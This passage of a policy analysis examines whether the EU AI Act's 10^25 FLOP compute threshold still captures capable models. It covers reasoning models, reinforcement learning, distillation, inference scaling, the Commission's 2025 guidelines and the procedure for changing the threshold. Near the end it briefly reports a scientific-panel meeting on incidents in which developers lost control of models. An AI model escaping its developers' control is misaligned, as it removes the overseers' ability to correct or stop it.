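If the aim is to cover every model as capable as the best of 2023, the threshold has clearly failed. V3 was at least that good with a third of the threshold compute, and cheaper and better models have followed every few months. How much this matters depends on whether models at the 2023 level are dangerous. The Act doesn't require them to stay in the systemic-risk tier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

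The threshold has done much better at covering the most powerful models. The leading closed models have no published compute figures, but their developers' budgets make it very unlikely that any of them was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 came closest to being a powerful model that the threshold missed, and V4.1-Flash is a partial miss.

Erben and colleagues similarly tell the Commission that it can use the threshold either to get early warning of new capabilities or to cover every model at a certain level of capability. The 2026 models suggest that, if V4-Flash is typical, a reasoning ability that first appears in the largest models reaches models well below 10^25 FLOP about six months later. The AI Office would have roughly that long to study a dangerous new capability while every model that has it is still above the threshold. After that, it would have to find the smaller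 models with that capability itself.

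## Do reasoning models break the link between training compute and capability?

Reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each answer, partly break the link. They have made the size of the main training run a much worse guide to what a model can do, but the Act counts cumulative training compute, which includes the reinforcement learning that makes a model good at reasoning. The count excludes the computation used to run the model and to train any larger model whose outputs it learned from. It is therefore most likely to mislead for small reasoning models that learned from larger ones.

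| Source of capability | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | Yes, including the practice answers the model generates |
| Longer reasoning when people use the model | No |
| Distillation from a larger model | The small model's own training counts, and usually the cost of generating the larger model's outputs, but not the larger model's training |

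### Reinforcement learning after the main run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Post-training used to take a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the main run. For DeepSeek-R1 they put post-training at about 20% of the total, more than they say they would have expected a year earlier. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was the other 80%, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half the threshold.

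Some developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. xAI said it used ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reports that this was roughly as much as xAI used for pre-training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if reinforcement learning accounted for half, it used 2.5 × 10^26. On either figure, the reinforcement learning alone was roughly ten times the EU threshold or more.

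There seem to be no comparable figures for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the leading labs as "laser focused" on scaling up reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show what share of the budget goes to it.

The most useful case from 2026 is Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public programming tests, and calls them comparable to state-of-the-art systems. A Cursor vice-president, quoted in Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, said that roughly a quarter of the training compute came from the Kimi base. Kimi K2.5 took about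 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total for Composer 2 would be:

4 × (5.9 × 10^24) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The base model was below the threshold and the finished model is probably more than twice above it. Anyone who looked only at Moonshot's training would put Composer 2 in the wrong tier. (Whether Cursor owes the upper-tier duties is a separate matter, and depends on how the Commission treats companies that modify someone else's model.)

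Reinforcement learning also makes the usual formula of six operations per parameter per training token less reliable. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on only one, each training token takes about 26 operations per parameter, six for training and two for each of the ten tokens generated. The European Commission (2025) expects providers to include the compute used to generate such discarded data.

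The imbalance was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. Erben and colleagues calculate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on that move took 10^11. An estimate that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much real capability. They think it mostly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. If so, the average attempt should improve while the best of many attempts stays about the same. Cursor measured both during Composer 2's training and found that both improved, so the model apparently learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least in programming.

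Cursor also gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each version through an identical reinforcement-learning run. Versions that were better at predicting code before the run gained more from it. This is some evidence that pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute work together, and it supports counting both.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

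Until 2025, OpenAI increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to better returns from post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques allowed the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the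 same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5, or do more post-training on a smaller model, mostly because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning on a large model needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at programming. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

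GPT-5 is good evidence against ranking models by training compute, but weak evidence against a 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the illustrative cost of $200 million would put it closer to 2 × 10^26 at Grok 4's cost per operation. GPT-5 could have used far less compute than either figure and still exceed the threshold. Kourabi and Patel trace o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series to the same base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the low end reaches the threshold before any reinforcement learning.

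The margin above 10^25 FLOP was not large, though. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have left most of them out.

Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, its compute would grow from 1% of the main training run's to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then multiply total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 models are now available, but there seems to be no public estimate of their training compute to check the prediction against.

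### Longer reasoning at the time of use

The Act does not count compute used after deployment toward the threshold. If a user lets a model reason for an hour instead of a minute, the answer may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same. Erben and colleagues defend this exclusion on the grounds that the people who deploy a model decide how much inference compute to use, while the threshold is aimed at developers.

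Ord's best-known objection targets this boundary. He first argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that scaling up inference could "derail" governance based on training compute. He cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Repeated increases could make up for a very large difference in training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

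Using 10,000 times as much compute for inference would have the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of between 81 and 10,000. That range includes the factor of 1,000 that Ord's argument requires. Inference on that scale is possible for a few tasks, since OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

The computation needed for each task limits the danger. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a small model that relies on this much computation would not spread quickly through the economy. Ord is more worried about uses where a few good answers are enough, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon.

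By October 2025, Ord had softened his conclusion. In the later paper, he describes inference scaling as a complication for compute thresholds but not necessarily a reason to abandon them. He points out that the largest models can reason for longer too, so the most capable systems are still likely to have taken a lot of training compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests the argument on public benchmark results. It groups models by estimated training compute and compares each group's best scores at different numbers of reasoning tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300.

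That is 14 times as many tokens to make up for a tenfold difference in training. (The paper's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, so one figure is probably a mistake.) Smaller models also tend to use less computation per token, so the difference in computation is probably smaller than the difference in tokens.

Extending these rates to Ord's thousandfold gap gives between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens. Ord's 10,000 is within that range, so the two roughly agree on the exchange rate between tokens and training compute, but they differ on how large a gap it applies to. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number. Longer reasoning can make up for a tenfold gap on some tests, but the data don't show that it can make up for a thousandfold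 gap.

In a comparison of two open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI, which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the task. Training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10^24 for the larger gpt-oss-120b, so both are below the threshold. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained about five times as much from extra reasoning on SciCode, which tests scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on the easier tau2-bench.

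These results deserve some caution. The work came out of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed AI treaty relies on compute thresholds, although the finding that distillation remains a problem is inconvenient for MIRI. There are few data points left once they are divided by training compute, tokens and date, and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where a model makes many attempts and a checker picks the best. This could push the plateau further out.

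### Distillation

Distillation is a harder case, because the smaller model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends 10^26 FLOP training a model with 100 billion active parameters, which then writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions for a smaller model. Writing them takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the solutions, takes another 6 × 10^23. Since the larger model's 10^26 FLOP isn't counted, the smaller model's cumulative compute is 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the threshold.

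Adding the larger model's training compute to the total would create worse problems. A small model trained on a few thousand of the larger model's answers would count as having used at least as much compute as the larger model. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to calculate what share of one model's training carries over to another. UltraFeedback, a public data set for post-training, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

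Distillation can also be part of a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to give equally good answers more quickly, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. At the end of its training, it had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so it played at a professional level even without search. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, though he stresses that no lab has shown that it does. All the reasoning in such a cycle takes place before release and counts towards the Act's total. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a cycle are in place, since the cost of reaching a given score on one major index has fallen about 73-fold a year, but has no direct evidence that labs are using one.

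### The small models that could be misclassified

The usual reply to all these objections, that reasoning models start from base models already above 10^25 FLOP, is true of Grok 4 and probably of OpenAI's main models, but clearly not of R1 or the two gpt-oss models.

The second part of the reply, that growing reinforcement-learning budgets push total compute up, is strongest for medium-sized models. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as the main run, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, any model with a main run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold. Under that assumption, Kimi K2.5 would cross it, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a main run of 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just below.

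Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Cursor trained Composer 2 almost entirely for programming, so it may be less capable at other tasks than its total training compute suggests.

The threshold is most likely to miss reasoning models trained with well below 5 × 10^24 FLOP, especially distilled ones. The evidence on what such models can do is mixed. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. But such small models seem to lack larger models' flexibility across subjects.

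According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer are likely to gain capabilities less than a year after they appear in the leading models.

Most of the published scores are for mathematics, science questions and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning help most in these areas, so the scores probably make small models look closer to the leading models than they are. They are little evidence of whether a small model could help with a biological weapon or run a cyberattack on its own. To find out, the AI Office would have to test the model on those tasks and let it reason at length, since it could look much weaker than it is if it answered quickly.

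## What did the Commission's 2025 guidelines settle?

The guidelines of 18 July 2025 settled most of the practical questions about what a provider has to count, when it has to notify, and who is responsible for a modified model. Their rule on modified models probably did the most good, because it keeps almost all fine-tuned variants from becoming separate regulatory cases. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, but they are not binding law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They left the 10^25 threshold unchanged and could do little about its age, because the number is in the Act itself.

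The AI Office had published earlier versions of these rules in a working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), which was open for comment from 22 April to 22 May. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that there was no draft before the final text, only this "Preliminary Approach". National governments saw an earlier version of the guidelines on 30 June. Most companies first saw the final rules 15 days before the duties began to apply, and some of the numbers had changed by a factor of ten or more.

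### Which models count as general-purpose?

A developer first has to know whether its model is general-purpose. The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, although its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on "a large amount of data". The European Commission used this to set an "indicative criterion". It considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

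That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000.

In April the figure was 10^22. The AI Office had based it on four models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later dropped some of these examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it didn't think they represented the models the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models on its new list took 10^23 FLOP or more to train. One of the seven has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

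Setting the figure at 10^23 FLOP rather than 10^22 spares many small developers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and 10^22 would have covered more, including university projects. The 10^23 figure will go out of date just as 10^25 does, but the Commission can change it by editing its guidelines.

The criterion is only a rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets it, but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In April the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as another likely exception. The final text omits that example and specifies that "text" includes code. Developers of programming models therefore have less support for claiming an exception, although they can still argue that a particular model is too narrow.

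### What goes into the total?

The general rule is that a provider counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP, with this invented breakdown:

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the practice answers | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
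| Exploratory experiments | 1 × 10^25 | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | 1 × 10^23 | No |

The developer's chips performed just over 5 × 10^25 operations, but about a fifth of them don't count. The Commission leaves out experiments that improve the model only through what researchers learn from them, testing that doesn't make the model more capable, and the training of any larger model used for distillation.

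If a developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, it has to count the compute that went into those weights toward the new model's total. Otherwise it could train a few models just under the threshold and combine them without crossing it.

Providers don't have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Taken literally, this would let the developer in the example cut 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing its data set. That could bring a model at 1.1 × 10^25 below the threshold, but not one at 4 × 10^25. Few developers would want to give good training data to their competitors, but the obligations they could avoid by doing so go beyond paperwork.

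The count for the lower tier includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so generating private synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

Providers can estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The guidelines describe the hardware and architecture methods, but a provider needs to use only one of them. Erben and colleagues had proposed using both.

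Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets more operations per second from each chip, but training a given model still takes the same number of operations.

In the example, a 30% error either way gives a range of 2.8 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold. The margin matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, where an honest provider could misjudge whether its model is over the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-4, 1.2 × 10^25, is in that range. The guidelines don't cover what a provider should do in this case. A cautious provider would notify the Commission, since fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

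The Commission doesn't count calculations that developers repeat to save memory, which they often do by discarding intermediate results during training and calculating them again later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter for each token from six to about eight. If a developer's utilisation figure includes the repetition, its hardware estimate will be a third too high until it corrects for this, which is enough to use up the whole margin.

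These rules removed much of the uncertainty about what "cumulative" means. They did less to make compute figures checkable, because a regulator would need detailed internal records to tell a training run from an experiment.

### When does a provider have to notify?

Suppose the developer in the example finishes its compute plan on 1 March and will start pre-training on 1 April. Its estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before training begins. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, here 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer reached it. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

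The April paper would have let providers notify the Commission of some models later than the final guidelines do. The AI Office wanted providers to estimate only pre-training compute before the main run, because pre-training was still "the vast majority" of the total. Under the final guidelines, they have to estimate all the compute they plan to use. A developer planning 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning now has to notify before it starts. Under the April approach, it could have waited until later training was about to push the model over the threshold. The change was well timed, since Grok 4, which used an unusually large share of reinforcement learning, came out the same month.

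Providers must keep counting compute for the model's whole lifecycle, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still cross the threshold through a later update.

Developers already training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, were supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission promised "particular consideration" for companies that had never had such a model.

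### Can rebuttals make up for an old threshold?

Providers of fairly ordinary large models can use rebuttal to leave the upper tier, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The same model becomes easier to exclude as the leading models improve.

In December 2023, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in the world, close to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok 4 was later trained with about 12 times that amount. If a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model were finished in late 2026 and had mediocre benchmark scores, its provider would have a reasonable case against classifying it as a systemic-risk model, but that case would fail for a model of any size that was efficient enough to rival the leading models.

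The provider's arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission recommends that the provider describe the expected use of tools and the context length, which is how much text the model can handle at once, in addition to benchmark results or forecasts. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear the provider's response.

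Providers can also concede that a model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. It is hard to think of a model for which this argument would succeed, since the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason.

The guidelines only partly address the prediction that the threshold would catch too many models. They set no benchmark score below which a rebuttal succeeds and no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. The Act also describes successful rebuttals as exceptional. If dozens of unremarkable models exceed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to grant these exceptions routinely, one model at a time, to correct for a threshold that is too low.

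The people who drafted the code's safety chapter had wanted the Commission to keep the upper tier small, but the guidelines don't do that for newly trained models. They also do nothing about efficient models below 10^25 FLOP.

### What happens when a company modifies someone else's model?

Companies often fine-tune existing models, and the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers. If every fine-tuned version of a systemic-risk model had counted as a new model, the systemic-risk tier could have grown to thousands of models.

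Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to be too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and meet the upper-tier duties.

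For an original trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is:

(4 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Very few modifications come close to the limit. Fine-tuning a dense model with 405 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the limit. Reaching the limit would take about 5.5 trillion tokens.

If the company can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. In the example, not knowing the original figure cuts the limit to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

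The April paper used fixed limits for every model, and the difference is largest for models in the lower tier.

| Original model | April limit (FLOP) | Final limit, compute known | Final limit, compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic-risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, lower tier | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For a 70-billion-parameter model in the second row, the April limit would have been about 8 billion tokens of extra training, which a small company could manage. The final limit is nearly 5 trillion tokens if the company knows how much compute was used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), called the changes since April "an interesting evolution" of the Commission's position, which understates the change to this limit.

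The Commission chose a relative limit because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat identical modifications differently depending on the size of the original. But the relative limit has an odd result for the largest models. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so if xAI released its weights, another company could train it further with 10^26 FLOP and still be well under a third of the original compute. A company that trained a new model from scratch with only 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be in the upper tier.

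The fallback can also be hard to apply. Its two limits differ by a factor of 100, and which one applies depends on whether the original model is a systemic-risk model. Kimi K3 could be on either side of 10^25, so a company that modified it and couldn't estimate its compute would have no easy way to tell which limit applied, because there is no public list of systemic-risk models.

### Can a modification push a model over the threshold?

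Composer 2, Cursor's programming model, is a large modification of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model in the lower tier. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so Cursor could add about 2 × 10^24 before becoming the provider of the modified model. It added roughly 1.8 × 10^25, nine times as much. Because Cursor started from existing weights, it also has to count Moonshot's compute, for a total of about 2.4 × 10^25. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it should therefore have notified the Commission, although it could argue that a model built for programming lacks high-impact capabilities overall.

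Under the indicative criterion, a smaller modification can take a model's total compute past the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the original developer stayed below the threshold and the modifier used less than a third of the original compute.

The April paper covered this case. A modifier that could be expected to know the original's compute would have become responsible once the original's and the modification's compute together passed 10^25 FLOP, because nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk. The Commission left this rule out of the final section on modifiers. The omission affects only a narrow range of originals, those between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but Kimi K3 could be one of them. The Commission could still find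 that the modification made a significant difference, or designate the model itself.

A company can become the provider of a model without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the second company counts as the provider. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, that could leave a small software firm with the full upper-tier duties.

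### When is a new version a new model?

In April the AI Office also proposed that a provider's changes to its own model could create a separate model if they used enough compute. The final guidelines instead treat everything the provider does to the model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, both before and after release.

This greatly reduces the number of models the AI Office has to track. It also avoids arguments over whether each monthly update is a new model. The duty to assess risks still continues for as long as the model is in use. The customer of a fine-tuning service may not count as a modifier either, because the Commission takes into account who controls the model's weights, and the original provider of the model usually controls them in such services.

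But treating all these versions as one model could delay enforcement. For older models, the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline "throughout their entire lifecycle". Kourabi and Patel trace the GPT-5 series to the same base as the 2024 model GPT-4o. If they are right, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 is legally a later stage of GPT-4o and has until 2027 to comply. That reading follows quite naturally from the text, but the Commission may well resist it, since it would exempt some of the most capable models of 2025 for two years.

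### Did the guidelines change in 2026?

The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines as of early December 2026. It promised to review them "as soon as it becomes necessary" and can amend or withdraw them, but it set no date.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version. The update still gives 10^23 FLOP as the current criterion, and the second date is exactly a year after the guidelines were actually published. In May 2026, the European Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also still referred to the 10^23 criterion, and it described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

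## Can the Commission change the threshold, and has it done so?

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but as of 5 December 2026 it had not. It also appears not to have published a draft change, or to have classified any model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model by individual decision. Its spokesperson said in spring 2025 that the threshold should be adjusted over time. Since then, governments, companies and outside experts have mostly asked for a higher threshold.

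### How the Commission would change it

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

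The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the article sets no deadline and leaves the Commission a lot of room to decide when a change is necessary. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. That law set a fixed deadline, which the Commission had missed by two years. Anyone who sued over the AI threshold would have to prove that an update had become necessary, which is much harder than proving that a deadline was missed.

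Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the national governments, adopts the delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend the deadline by another three months. They can reject the act but can't amend it. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so France and Germany could not block a change on their own.

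The Act gives the Commission this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

The Act fixes only the length of the objection period. The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

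| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing a draft and consulting national experts | Several months, with no limit |
| Public comment on the draft | 4 weeks |
| Revision, translation and formal adoption | 1 to 2 months |
| Objection period | 3 months, or 6 if extended |

A change would therefore take about five to nine months from the publication of a draft, or slightly less if the Parliament and the Council both said early that they wouldn't object. If the Commission published a draft in January 2027, the new number would start to apply between June and October. On the earlier trend of 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would grow two- to threefold in that time.

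### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate an individual model without changing the threshold, with or without an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the national governments sit, and can demand documents from the provider or test the model. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

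Designating a single efficient model is much more precise than lowering the threshold, because it affects only that model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the Commission would have had to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^24 to cover it through the presumption. That would also have covered Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, and Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, although neither could reason nearly as well as R1.

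The drawback is that somebody has to notice the model and collect evidence about it, usually after its release. With an open-weight model like R1, copies people have already downloaded stay in circulation, whatever duties the provider then takes on.

Much of what the Commission needs for this has only existed since the summer of 2026. It appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The rules on alerts and the powers to demand information and access to a model have applied only since 2 August. Before then, the Commission could designate a model only on its own initiative and had few ways to make a provider hand over evidence.

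The panel's members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and their expertise includes measuring compute, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. There is no public sign that it has sent an alert about a model below the threshold, or that the Commission has designated one. The Commission still hasn't published its list of systemic-risk models, where a designation would appear, so the lack of a public sign is weaker evidence that it hasn't designated any.

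### Who asked for a change?

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria before the duties began to apply on 2 August (reported by Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France also wanted a "legislative pause" for the rest of the Commission's term. The two requests are compatible because a delegated act can change the threshold without reopening the law.

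France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral would clearly have benefited. France had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, when Mistral was still too small for the upper tier. By February 2025, Epoch AI counted Mistral Large 2 among the models above the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025). Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have excluded that model.

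That spring Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for tech sovereignty, said that large numbers of models had probably been trained with more compute than the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less. He said the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. His statement appears in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

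Regnier didn't say whether the number should go up or down, but under the powers he listed, the Commission could both raise it to exclude ordinary large models and designate the few efficient ones that matter. Out-Law called it "highly likely" that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek.

Some companies also wanted a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than the law had intended. The timetable was never realistic. The submission responded to the AI Office's consultation on the guidelines, which opened on 22 April, less than 15 weeks before 2 August, and the objection period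 alone takes three months.

The same submission asked the AI Office to drop a proposed rule under which a small modification could push someone else's model over 10^25, and the final guidelines left that rule out. Other groups may have made the same request, so this doesn't show that the submission persuaded anyone. The Commission could change its guidelines much more easily than the threshold.

The people who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted a narrower upper tier for a different reason. They had written its detailed commitments for a few providers at the frontier. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they listed what the Commission could do besides changing the threshold: set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds not based on compute, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced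 capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting, publicly supported revising the threshold.

There seems to have been no comparable campaign for a lower threshold. The case for lowering it comes mainly from technical evidence such as DeepSeek's results, and a lower threshold would impose duties on companies that currently have none. A government that wanted to cover efficient models could also ask the Commission to designate them, which would draw fewer objections.

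### The advice to raise it to 10^26

The most detailed case for a higher threshold is in the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues. They recommend 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the regulator could then examine properly.

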